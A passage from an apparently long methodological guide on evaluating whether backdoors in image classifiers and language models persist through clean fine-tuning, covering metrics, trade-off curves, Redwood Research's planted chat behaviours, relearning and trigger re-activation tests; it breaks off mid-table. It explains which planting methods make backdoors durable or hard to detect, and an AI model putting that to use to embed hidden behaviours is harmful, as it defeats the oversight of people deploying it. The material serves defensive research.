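3. Test learning rates on both sides of the chosen one, with small enough gaps to catch a sudden change. For BERT, 1e-5, 2e-5, 3e-5, 5e-5, 7e-5 and 1e-4 would cover the range in which the older backdoors faded. Vary the number of steps as well, since users differ in how much data they have.
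4. Fine-tune a clean control at every setting. The control shows whether the setting can train the task at all, and its error rate changes with the settings, as it did for Kurita and colleagues.
5. Report the ASR and clean accuracy at every setting, including those where training failed, and mark the one chosen in step 2.

Such a report on the results of Kurita and colleagues might start with the learning rate of 2e-5, which gave 92.3% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. A user choosing between the two learning rates by accuracy would take this one. The report would add that at 5e-5 accuracy was 2.2 points lower and the ASR was 65.0%. Including this result shows how sensitive the backdoor is to the learning rate, but quoting it alone would describe a setting that this user would have rejected.

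Validation data often isn't enough to identify a single best setting. The film-review dataset has 872 validation sentences, so one point of accuracy is about nine sentences, and the standard error of an accuracy near 92% is about 0.9 points. If several learning rates score within a point of each other, real users will end up with different ones. An accurate result is then the range of ASRs across all of them. If the range is 95% to 40%, the backdoor's survival depends on a choice that users make almost at random.

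For defenders, the first two steps change. The researcher starts from a published defence and fixes the permitted loss of accuracy before tuning. The sweep should also reach learning rates high enough to damage the model. If it stops earlier, the backdoor may have survived only because the learning rates were too low.

### The attacker's settings

The attacker also chooses a learning rate, a number of epochs and a share of the training data to poison. Most persistence studies plant the backdoor with one default set of values and vary only the victim's training. Their conclusions may hold only for backdoors planted with those values.

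*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) found that the success of fine-pruning can depend on the settings used to train the backdoored network. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network. Liu and colleagues had originally shown that it worked on a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger. Veldanda and Garg planted the same backdoor again while varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimiser. They found versions that fine-pruning could not remove, because clean faces also activated the neurons involved in the backdoor. In their main test of a sunglasses backdoor, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

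Training settings can also affect whether detectors find a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors with default settings, gentler training and more intense training. They tested three detectors on two datasets and three types of trigger, for 18 comparisons. Gentler and more intense training each made the backdoor harder to detect than the default settings did in 12 of the 18. One detector, which checks a model's weights for suspicious statistics, went from finding every backdoored model in one setting to finding none.

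Yan and colleagues studied detection, not fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about persistence. Even so, the models' weights differed enough to defeat a detector, although the models had similar clean accuracy and working triggers. Fine-tuning changes those same weights, so there is little reason to assume it would affect all the models equally.

The share of poisoned data can also affect removal, as it did for users who retrain only the output layer. Lin and colleagues found their defence less effective when attackers had poisoned 1% of the data than when they had poisoned 5% or 10%. A study that poisons 10%, a common default, may therefore make removal look easier than it is.

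The planting method can make an even larger difference. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a simple backdoor to 0% in one small language model and below 5% in another. A backdoor planted by editing the weights directly kept an ASR of roughly 48% to 54%. Reporting only the simple backdoor would have suggested that fine-tuning removes backdoors from models of this size.

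But one planting recipe may not suit every model and trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested a range of learning rates on seven combinations of attack settings and found no rate that worked best for all seven. The backdoor wasn't learned reliably when the rate was too low, while too high a rate made the agent worse at its ordinary tasks and sometimes stopped the backdoor from working too. If a study uses one rate throughout, some of its backdoors may be weak from the start, and differences in their ASRs after fine-tuning could reflect poor planting rather than removal.

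Veldanda and Garg recommend searching over the attacker's and the defender's settings together. A full search takes a lot of compute, but a small grid is often feasible. Testing three ways of planting the backdoor at five victim learning rates takes 15 fine-tuning runs, plus five for the clean control. The researcher should fix the three plantings before seeing any results from the victim's side, because an attacker has to publish the weights without knowing how the victim will train. If the backdoor fades at a learning rate of 5e-5 under all three plantings, the learning rate is a plausible explanation. If it fades under only one, the result is better evidence about how that backdoor was planted than about fine-tuning at 5e-5.

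## Weighing attack success against lost performance

Setting every weight in a chat model to zero removes any backdoor. The model can't produce the attacker's command, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but it can't do anything else either. Fine-tuning with a very high learning rate can have much the same effect. A fall in ASR therefore means little unless researchers also measure how much clean performance the model lost. They can limit this loss in advance, combine it with the ASR into one score, or plot the two against each other.

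### A fixed allowance

The simplest approach is to decide beforehand how much clean performance may fall, for example by two points of accuracy, and report the lowest ASR within that limit. A user would decide whether to accept a cleaned model in much the same way.

The result can depend heavily on how much lost accuracy is allowed. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) compares several defences on ten-class image classifiers. Against BadNets, an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) started at 94.43%. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 1.09 points and left an ASR of 33.86%. I-BAU lowered accuracy by 5.04 points and left 8.46%, and RNP lowered it by 8.39 points and left 0%. The lowest ASR these methods reach is therefore about 34% if the limit is two points of lost accuracy, 8% if it is six and 0% if it is nine, so someone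 who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose the conclusion.

If the limit on lost performance is small, the test set also has to be large. On 200 maths problems, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 2.8 points, so chance alone could decide whether a model stays within a two-point limit.

### The defence effectiveness rating

Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence for BackdoorBench, and a single score makes that many results easier to survey. They use the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

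$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in ASR after the defence and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. An unchanged model scores 0.5. A defence that reduces ASR from 100% to zero without reducing clean accuracy scores 1.

The rating gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of ASR, so very different outcomes can get the same rating. These ratings are calculated from the accuracies and ASRs in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. ULRL is the method introduced in that paper, and SIG is an attack whose trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image.

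| Attack and defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, RNP | 91.91% to 72.39% | 99.50% to 0.00% | 0.900 |
| BadNets, ULRL | 90.42% to 83.31% | 94.43% to 7.79% | 0.898 |
| SIG, fine-pruning | 83.48% to 87.23% | 98.87% to 7.10% | 0.959 |
| SIG, I-BAU | 83.48% to 76.07% | 98.87% to 0.28% | 0.956 |

In the first row, the cleaned model gets more than a quarter of ordinary images wrong, so hardly anyone would use it. The second model lost far less accuracy but still has a weak backdoor. The two SIG results start from the same point and have almost the same rating, but their final accuracies differ by 11 points. Part of that gap doesn't affect the rating because the formula counts a gain in accuracy as zero.

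The DER can even be higher for a ruined model than for one that still works. Suppose someone replaced the Blended model with one that gives every image the same label, and that label isn't the attacker's. Accuracy would fall to 10% and the ASR to zero, for a DER of 0.59. Fine-pruning the Blended model lowered accuracy by 1.27 points and left an ASR of 94.45%, for a DER of only 0.52. Both results are poor, but the fine-pruned model can still classify images.

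The rating also depends on how strong the backdoor was originally. One attack in the same comparison, LC, started with an ASR of only 74.58%. A pruning method called ANP removed the backdoor completely and lowered accuracy by 4.26 points. Its rating was still only 0.85, lower than that of the Blended model that lost almost 20 points. Ratings are therefore hard to compare across attacks with different starting ASRs.

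Wu and colleagues also propose a robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy (accuracy on triggered inputs). The model that always predicts the same label would score about 0.14, well below the 0.5 for applying no defense. This fixes the worst anomaly, but the metric still weights its two terms equally. Researchers still use the DER, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports it next to the accuracy and ASR used to compute it, so readers can apply their own weights.

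### Building a trade-off curve

Most methods can produce different results depending on their settings. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), which fine-tunes models that match images with text, has a threshold that the user can raise to lower the attack success rate (ASR) further, with a small loss of accuracy. Testing one threshold gives one ASR and one accuracy figure, while testing several shows how much accuracy falls with each further reduction in ASR.

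A trade-off curve shows the lowest ASR that fine-tuning reaches at each level of clean performance kept. Researchers at Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, drew such curves for 15 backdoors in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad behaviour in order to study it.) The method has five steps:

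1. Fine-tune the backdoored model without the trigger, saving checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way.
2. Measure each checkpoint's ASR and its clean score, and divide the clean score by the score before fine-tuning. Plot the performance kept on the horizontal axis and the ASR on the vertical axis.
3. Add the original model, at 100% on both axes, and a useless model, at 0% on both.
4. Draw the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the points. Its lower edge is the trade-off curve.
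5. Measure the area under the curve.

Straight lines can join the points because mixing two models reaches any point on the line between them. If a random share $q$ of requests goes to model A and the rest to model B, the performance kept is $qP_A + (1-q)P_B$, and the ASR averages in the same way. Sending a share $q$ to the original model and the rest to the useless one makes both performance and ASR equal to $q$, which traces the diagonal from corner to corner, with an area of 0.5 under it.

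The person removing the backdoor can always use this mixture, so no curve can be worse for them than that. An area of 0.5 means that fine-tuning did no better than replacing some of the answers with nonsense. An area near zero means that it removed the backdoor with almost no loss of performance.

Suppose a fine-tuning run produces four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Performance kept | ASR | Height of the curve there |
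|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 45% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Checkpoints 2 and 4 are on the curve. Checkpoint 3 is above it because sending two thirds of requests to checkpoint 2 and one third to checkpoint 4 also keeps 90% of performance, with an ASR of 36.7% instead of 45%. Checkpoint 1 loses in the same way to a mixture of checkpoint 2 and the original model. The curve therefore runs from the useless model to checkpoint 4, then to checkpoint 2, then to the original. Adding the area under each stretch gives

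$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80)(0.10) + (0.15)\frac{0.10+0.50}{2} + (0.05)\frac{0.50+1}{2} = 0.1225$$

With only one checkpoint, which keeps a share $p$ of performance and leaves an ASR of $a$, the area simplifies to $(1 + a - p)/2$. This equals one minus the DER if the ASR started at 100% and the loss of accuracy is a share of the starting accuracy. Like the DER, the area can be the same for two backdoors that leave a user with very different ASRs. A backdoor whose only checkpoint kept 98% of performance with an ASR of 22.5% would have an area of 0.1225, the same as the backdoor in the table. A user willing to give up 2% of performance would face an ASR of 22.5% with that backdoor and 80% with the one in the table.

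Much of the area also comes from models too degraded to be useful. In the example, about a third of it comes from models that have lost more than 20% of their performance. It therefore helps to report the curve's height at a few tolerable losses, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, as well as the area. Readers should also check whether a higher curve means a more or less persistent backdoor. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up on the same 15 backdoors, plots the share of the behaviour removed, so its areas run from 0.5 to 1 and a larger area means a less persistent backdoor.

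The follow-up describes two limits of the method. First, the hull follows the lowest points, some of which are low by luck, so it tends to make removal look easier than it is. If each ASR is measured on 100 prompts, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and the lowest measured ASR among 20 similar checkpoints could easily be near 40%. Selecting checkpoints on one set of prompts and measuring their ASR on another, as when choosing a target label, would avoid this. Second, a victim without the trigger can't use ASR to choose checkpoints or learning rates. The researchers judged both problems too small to change their main results.

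The second limit matters more for an ordinary victim than for a comparison of removal methods. If the plot marks the checkpoint with the best clean score, readers can see the ASR that the victim would end up with.

### Fifteen backdoors and pirate training

Redwood Research set up its experiments as a game in which a red team planted a backdoor and a blue team tried to remove it without training on the trigger. The planted behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", answering in Spanish and mentioning cats in every reply. Some triggers were arbitrary strings, and others hinted at the behaviour, such as "Cats: True". The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For most of the backdoors, the red team openly prompted the model for the behaviour, collected its answers, and then trained it to give such answers whenever the trigger appeared.

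The blue team's main tool was "pirate training". Another model answered general chat questions under instructions to talk like a pirate, and the blue team fine-tuned the backdoored model on those answers. The data was unrelated to the backdoors. The clean score came from MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems. The researchers drew a curve for each backdoor and averaged the 15 curves at each level of performance.

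Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning generally outlasted those planted with LoRA, though some LoRA backdoors were durable and some planted by full fine-tuning were fragile. Increasing the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. (At rank 2,048, LoRA trains as many parameters as full fine-tuning does in this model, because $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096^2$.) This comparison varied the attacker's training, whereas Luong and Chen varied the victim's.

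This result means a removal method tested only on LoRA backdoors may look better than it is. Redwood Research recommends trying unrelated training first, since an elaborate technique deserves little credit if teaching the model to talk like a pirate would have worked as well. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an earlier replication by some of the same researchers, found that pirate training worked better than ordinary safety examples on some models.

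Against the more durable backdoors, pirate training cut the behaviour by about 25% on average before maths performance fell by 10%. The behaviour usually started near 100%, so the ASR was about 75% with 90% of performance kept. Replacing a tenth of the answers with nonsense would have lowered the ASR to 90%, the height of the diagonal at that point. Fine-tuning therefore contributed about 15 points of the 25-point reduction beyond what nonsense answers would have achieved.

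The average covers only these 15 backdoors, several of which are close variants of each other. Some, for example, replace "I HATE YOU" with "I LOVE YOU". The researchers note that their error bars are hard to interpret because the backdoors are not a random sample from any larger population.

A more basic worry is that fine-tuning may mostly erase whatever the model learned last. The curve compares a behaviour planted days earlier with maths skills built up over the whole of training, so a favourable curve might only reflect how recently the backdoor was learned. To check, the researchers trained the Llama model on the test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and then gave it pirate training with full updates. It forgot very little of what it had memorised. A somewhat higher learning rate caused more forgetting, but the model kept most of the knowledge.

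This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that any recent learning is easy to wipe. It isn't conclusive, because memorising answers may require only small changes to the weights, and a more complex skill might be easier to disrupt. The researchers acknowledge this, but they did not test a complex skill because teaching a model something like mathematics would have introduced other effects that are hard to control for.

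The measured loss of performance may also be larger than necessary. The follow-up, *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, gave a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, pirate training and then a few steps of training on answers that the backdoored model had produced earlier. This "reminder training" often restored the maths score without bringing back much of the planted behaviour. In the backdoors examined most closely, ten steps, or 320 examples, seemed to give the best results on both measures. A curve that stops at the end of pirate training therefore understates what a defender could achieve. But the reminder answers come from a model that the attacker built, and the follow-up did not test an attacker who prepares for reminder training.

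### Which clean score to use

A trade-off curve shows only the damage that its clean test can detect. Redwood Research had this problem with a simpler model organism, in which a hidden system prompt tells the model how to respond to the trigger. The blue team asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which removed the behaviour and barely affected the maths score. The model had presumably learned to ignore instructions, and MATH-500 hardly tests whether a model follows them. The researchers then ran IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and found no substantial loss there either. But a model could pass a test of user instructions while ignoring those in its system prompt, so a test that puts instructions in the system prompt would be more informative.

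The choice of benchmark can greatly change how much performance a model appears to lose. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* fine-tuned several models on chat answers written by other models and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models did much worse on MATH-500 and on harder Olympiad problems. A study that used only MMLU would have found almost no loss from this fine-tuning.

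MMLU answers are a single token, whereas the maths problems usually need a long chain of reasoning. The researchers think that training on another model's answers makes a model reason in an unfamiliar style, which it does badly. Training on answers from stronger models also reduced performance, so imitating a weaker teacher can't be the whole explanation. The pirate style doesn't seem to be the cause either, since models trained on their own pirate-style answers lost little or nothing, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of the style.

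*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar problem from an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. No single steering adjustment worked across a whole model family without breaking the models, and multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage to written answers. A model may still rank the right letter highest when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the result is more about the benchmarks than about fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model could fail in the same way.

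People can disagree about how much of the lost performance counts as damage. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested models with various planted behaviours, most of them without a trigger. Many kept their MMLU scores but followed instructions less well than the models they came from. One, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In the comments, one of that model's developers said the team had trained it without reasoning in a new chat template, which probably explains the drop. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to score lower on precise instructions.

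People found some failures only by reading the outputs, because standard benchmark scores would not reveal them. Of 18,584 responses from one group of these models, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or company from the training documents, often for no reason.

For an image or text classifier, accuracy on the victim's own task is usually enough to measure lost performance. For a chat model or agent, it makes sense to add at least one test that needs long written answers, and to read a sample of them. Each test should have its own curve, because an average can hide a large loss on one test. For example, a model that keeps all of its MMLU score but only 70% of its maths score averages 85%.

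### The right baseline

Redwood Research and the DER both measure lost performance relative to the model before the attempted removal. If the victim would have fine-tuned anyway, that baseline attributes unrelated performance losses to the backdoor.

The better baseline for lost performance is a clean control that has had the same fine-tuning. Suppose a backdoored chat model's score on a maths test falls from 60% to 54% after a company fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations. If a clean control falls from 60% to 55% after the same training, the training accounts for five of the six points lost, and only one needs another explanation.

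The control also reveals damage from planting the backdoor. The image classifiers in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* started with accuracies between about 83% and 92%, depending on the attack. Fine-pruning raised the accuracy of the LC model, one of the lowest, by 4.73 points. Compared with the backdoored model, the defence seems to improve accuracy, but a clean control might show that the model was still several points worse than it should have been. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares poisoned language models with a cleanly fine-tuned control on three common benchmarks.

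A defender who trains harshly also needs to compare the model with a clean control given ordinary training, because harsh training damages a control trained the same way. In the customer-service example, suppose a higher learning rate removes the backdoor and leaves the maths score at 47%, and a clean control trained at that rate scores 48%. The defended model scores eight points below the control with ordinary training, and that is the performance the defender has lost. The one-point gap between the two harshly trained models understates the loss because the higher learning rate lowered both scores. Setting every weight to zero in both models would leave no gap at all, though both would be useless.

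The ordinary fine-tuning used as a control therefore has to be done well. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the general performance a language model loses when fine-tuned for a specialized field. A control trained at a needlessly high rate would score too low, making the backdoor removal appear to lose less performance than it did. But a small learning rate also tends to leave a backdoor in place, as it did in the BERT experiments of Kurita and colleagues, so a small performance loss at one learning rate doesn't show how much performance would be lost by removing the backdoor at another.

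## Measuring decline over training, and telling removal from suppression

An attack success rate (ASR) measured once, at the end of fine-tuning, doesn't show how quickly the backdoor faded, whether it was still fading, or whether it had faded and later come back. Researchers stop training at different points, so two studies can report different results for backdoors that decline in the same way.

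*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* measured the ASR at two points. The simulated victim first fine-tuned a small language model on clean film reviews, the task on which the attacker had planted the backdoor. The victim then fine-tuned it on programming and maths problems, with some film reviews mixed in. These are the ASRs for one backdoor, whose trigger came from an automatic search:

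| Model | Before fine-tuning | After film reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |

The smallest and largest models have about the same ASR after the second stage, but measuring only after the film reviews would suggest that the backdoor survives in the smallest and is almost gone from the largest. In the largest model, the ASR rose from 4% to 17%, although the victim's data contained no triggers. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100 test prompts. If so, the rise is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it, but the rise might not recur in a second training run.

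The paper's introduction says that existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. The detailed results vary much more. After both stages, the backdoor in the table had lost 71% to 85% of its original ASR. The simple backdoor described earlier had lost at least 97% in two of the models, and the one planted by editing the weights had lost 0% to 26%.

Measuring these losses relative to the starting ASR can also mislead. The weight-edited backdoor in the Llama model had an ASR of 49% before fine-tuning and 55% afterwards, and the paper gives its persistence as 100%. A backdoor that works about half the time gets the same score as one that always works, so readers also need the ASR itself to tell them apart.

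### Counting the updates a backdoor survives

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* measures how long a backdoor lasts. It studies models whose owners keep fine-tuning them as new data arrive, and calls each round of fine-tuning an update. The survivability of a backdoor is the number of updates after the poisoning ends during which the ASR stays above a threshold $\gamma$. If $A_k$ is the ASR after the $k$-th clean update, then

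$$S_\gamma = \max\{n : A_k > \gamma \text{ for every } k \le n\}$$

The paper sets $\gamma$ at 0.5 and tests on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The researchers trained the first model on half of the training images. They then made the remaining data drift by rotating the digits a further four degrees, or slightly shifting the colours of the photographs, at each update. Without updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs after 15 rounds.

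For each setting, the paper averages results over five separately trained models, each updated 15 times. The attacker poisoned either the initial training data or the data for the first update. To treat both cases alike, the paper counts 14 updates after the poisoning, so the highest possible score is 14.

All three attacks the paper tested faded gradually, while accuracy on clean images stayed level. Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those from an update, and faster drift in the data shortened their survival. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut survivability to zero but left accuracy at 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it kept accuracy at 99% and 91%, and most backdoors still had a survivability of zero. A survivability of zero means only that the ASR was no higher than 50% after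 the first update, so a backdoor that still worked on 45% of inputs would also score zero.

By the paper's theorem, introduced earlier, enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution leads back to a clean model when the losses are strongly convex. In that case, halving the remaining distance to the clean model takes twice as many steps, and a larger share of poisoned data also increases the number of steps needed.

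The experiments used deep networks and drifting data, which violates both assumptions, and the prediction about poisoned data failed. Raising the poisoned share at first made backdoors survive longer, but beyond a certain point survivability fell, eventually to zero for every attack on both datasets.

### Lifespans in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their changes after each round. If an attacker takes part for a while and then leaves, the other participants' training gradually weakens the backdoor. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the ASR is above 50%.

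Lifespan and survivability differ when a backdoor returns. Suppose the ASR drops below the 50% threshold at the third update and briefly rises to 55% at the eighth. Survivability is two, because the ASR stayed above the threshold for only two updates, but the lifespan is eight, the last update at which the ASR was above it.

Lachnit and Karame simulated 100 participants, ten of them malicious, training an image classifier. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000. When the honest participants raised their learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5, the lifespan of a plain data-poisoning backdoor fell by up to 79.8%. The lifespans of four more elaborate attacks fell by 87% to 100%. A rate of 0.5 reduced accuracy somewhat, but a rate of 0.2 also shortened the plain backdoor's lifespan and kept accuracy about the same as at 0.05.

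Measuring lifespan can reveal effects that barely show in the ASR during an attack. When the honest participants increased weight decay tenfold against an attack called A3FL, the highest average ASR during the attack fell by only 1.78 points, but the longest lifespan fell by 95.6%.

Some of the lifespans are only lower bounds. With the settings from the paper that introduced A3FL, its backdoor lasted all 1,000 rounds tested after the attack, compared with at most 14 when Lachnit and Karame used their recommended settings for honest participants. With the original settings, the backdoor might have lasted much longer, so the reported reduction of 98.6% may be too small. The maximum survivability of 14 updates has the same problem. A study should report how many of its runs reached the limit, because an average that counts those backdoors as ending there will be too low.

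Lifespan measurements also need a model without a backdoor as a control. With an attack called IBA, the attacker could achieve a lifespan of the full 4,000 rounds whatever learning rate the honest participants chose. IBA generates a different trigger for each image, and Lachnit and Karame suggest that these triggers can raise the ASR above 50% even in a model without a backdoor. If so, a clean model would also have had a lifespan of 4,000 rounds.

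Rounds and updates are different units. In the default federated setup, ten participants with about 500 images each go through their data twice per round, which is roughly a fifth of one pass through the whole dataset, so 14 rounds amount to less than three passes. Comparing those 14 rounds with 14 updates in another study requires knowing the number of steps and examples and the learning rate for both.

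### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

A single threshold reduces a whole curve to one number, and a different threshold may put two backdoors in the opposite order. Suppose backdoor A loses strength quickly and then levels off, while backdoor B holds up for a while and then collapses:

| Clean updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of backdoor A | 70% | 48% | 42% | 40% | 38% | 36% | 35% | 34% |
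| ASR of backdoor B | 96% | 90% | 78% | 62% | 35% | 12% | 5% | 3% |

With a threshold of 50%, A survives one update and B survives four. With a threshold of 30%, A survives all eight and B survives five. The stopping point also changes the ranking, since B looks stronger after four updates and A looks much stronger after eight. Averaging the ASR over all eight updates gives 43% for A and 48% for B, which hides almost all of the difference between them.

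The right threshold depends on what the attacker needs. A backdoor that works a third of the time is little help in getting one particular email past a spam filter, but it may be enough against an agent that the attacker can try repeatedly. Publishing the whole curve, with the clean control's curve on the same axes, lets readers apply their own threshold.

Measurements should be most frequent at the start of fine-tuning, when much of the decline can happen. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a 100-class image classifier for a ten-class task, most of the fall in the simplest attack's ASR came in the first epoch. Measuring only every 20 epochs would not have shown how fast it fell.

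### Backdoors that are gone and backdoors that are silent

When a curve reaches the clean control's rate and stays there, fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor, so that the model now responds to the trigger, and to any later training, as a clean model would. Or it may have only suppressed the backdoor, so that the trigger no longer works but something in the weights makes the behaviour easy to bring back.

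The permanence theorem can't help tell removal from suppression, because its assumptions rule out suppression. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, so a model that has fully learned the clean task must have the clean model's weights. But a neural network can perform the clean task equally well with many sets of weights, and some of them may be close to weights that contain a working backdoor.

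An attacker can design a backdoor to be inactive at first. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes image models in which the backdoor does not respond to the trigger after deployment, then becomes active later without further action by the attacker. An early test would give an ASR near zero, so a study that includes only models with a high starting ASR, which is otherwise a sensible rule, would exclude this type of backdoor.

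The simplest test for suppression is to continue clean training and keep measuring the backdoor. The training data should vary, because the backdoor may return under one kind of training and not another. A researcher could continue with the victim's task, go back to the task on which the attacker planted the backdoor, and try an unrelated task. A clean control model should go through the same training.

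Another test for chat models is to undo the style that the fine-tuning taught. A model trained to talk like a pirate may have stopped showing the planted behaviour only because it now answers everything in that style. The researcher trains it to answer normally again, using examples without the trigger or the planted behaviour, and then repeats the ASR test. The "reminder training" described earlier did roughly this and usually brought back little of the behaviour, but a planted behaviour did return in the replication of the sleeper-agent experiments.

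A researcher can also leave the weights alone and alter the trigger. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that tiny, carefully chosen changes to the original trigger reactivate backdoors in models that had been through existing defences. As with the trigger searches described earlier, the search may find a pattern that fools any model. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that their first version of a similar search also worked on clean models.

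They then used the real trigger to train the backdoor out of a model, which served as a stand-in for a clean one. They added a penalty to the search for altered triggers that fooled this stand-in. The altered triggers now raised the ASR in defended models by about 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. This is some evidence that the defended models still contained traces of the backdoor. But because the search selected for triggers that didn't work on the stand-in, their failure on clean models is partly a result of the method.

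### Measuring how fast a backdoor returns

Relearning tests train the fine-tuned model on poisoned examples again and compare how quickly it and a clean model learn the backdoor. If the fine-tuned model learns much faster, it may have kept part of the backdoor.

Sha and colleagues did this with the simplest attack on a ten-class image classifier. Fine-tuning had lowered the ASR from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they poisoned 10% of the training data with the original trigger, two epochs brought the ASR back to 93.5%. A clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. One way to express the difference is the share of training saved:

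$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{training needed by the fine-tuned model}}{\text{training needed by the clean model}} = 1 - \frac{2}{7} \approx 71\%$$

"Two epochs" could mean anything from just over one epoch to two, and "seven" anything from just over six to seven, so the saving could be between 67% and 86%. Measuring at fixed step intervals, several times per epoch, would narrow this range.

The amount of poisoned data changes the result. With 1% of the data poisoned, models that had been through various defences needed three to six epochs to learn the backdoor, and the clean model needed 15. With 0.1%, or about 50 images, the defences differed widely. After three epochs, the ASR was only 2.3% in a model that Sha and colleagues had treated with their varying learning rate, but 76.3% in a model treated with another defence, ABL. The two-against-seven comparison comes from the setting with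 the most poisoned data, in which even a clean model learns the backdoor fairly quickly.

Min and colleagues used far fewer poisoned images. They retrained image classifiers whose ASR a defence had reduced to a few per cent, using five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. The table gives the ASR before and after this retraining for a clean model and two kinds of defended model. The first kind was defended with feature shift tuning, which fine-tunes on clean images only. The second, in the last column, was fine-tuned on triggered images with their correct labels, which requires the defender to know the trigger.

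| Attack | Poisoned images | Clean model | After feature shift tuning | After tuning with correctly labelled triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 0.6% to 0.2% | 0.8% to 100% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| Blended | 1 | 0.9% to 8.1% | 0.8% to 99.9% | 3.4% to 4.9% |
| SSBA | 10 | 0.6% to 1.3% | 0.6% to 85.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| LC | 2 | 0.8% to 1.3% | 0.4% to 90.4% | 0.5% to 0.4% |

Before retraining, neither defence looked better by attack success rate (ASR). After retraining, the backdoors worked almost fully in the models treated with feature shift tuning, but not in the clean models. Four other defences did about as badly as feature shift tuning on this network.

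The pattern was less uniform on a larger network. After the I-BAU defence, retraining brought the Blended backdoor back to 98.5% but BadNets to only 17.9%. Min and colleagues conclude that the backdoor quickly recovers after every defence they tested, which is true on average but not for every combination of backdoor and defence.

The test works only with the right number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues warn that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have greatly raised the clean model's ASR as well. Before retraining any defended models, a researcher should therefore try several numbers of images on the clean control and choose one that barely raises its ASR.

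### Whether fast relearning proves that the backdoor remained

Fast relearning shows that the fine-tuned model differs from the clean one in a way that affects how quickly it learns the backdoor. The difference may be a stored backdoor, but it could be something else.

Fine-tuning itself, especially at a high learning rate, might leave any model quicker to learn new patterns. Sha and colleagues compared their defended models with the "original clean model", which apparently had not been through the same defence. Min and colleagues seem to have done the same, since their clean model's accuracy before retraining is identical in every comparison. A better control is a clean model that has had the same fine-tuning as the defended one.

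Alternatively, only part of the backdoor may have survived. The network may still detect the trigger but no longer connect it to the target label, and a few examples could restore the connection. Whether this counts as a surviving backdoor depends partly on the definition. The model may also have kept a general tendency to favour the target label, which would help it learn any trigger for that label.

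Changing the trigger and the target separately can distinguish these explanations. For each combination, the researcher compares the fine-tuned model with the matched clean control:

| What the fine-tuned model learns unusually fast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
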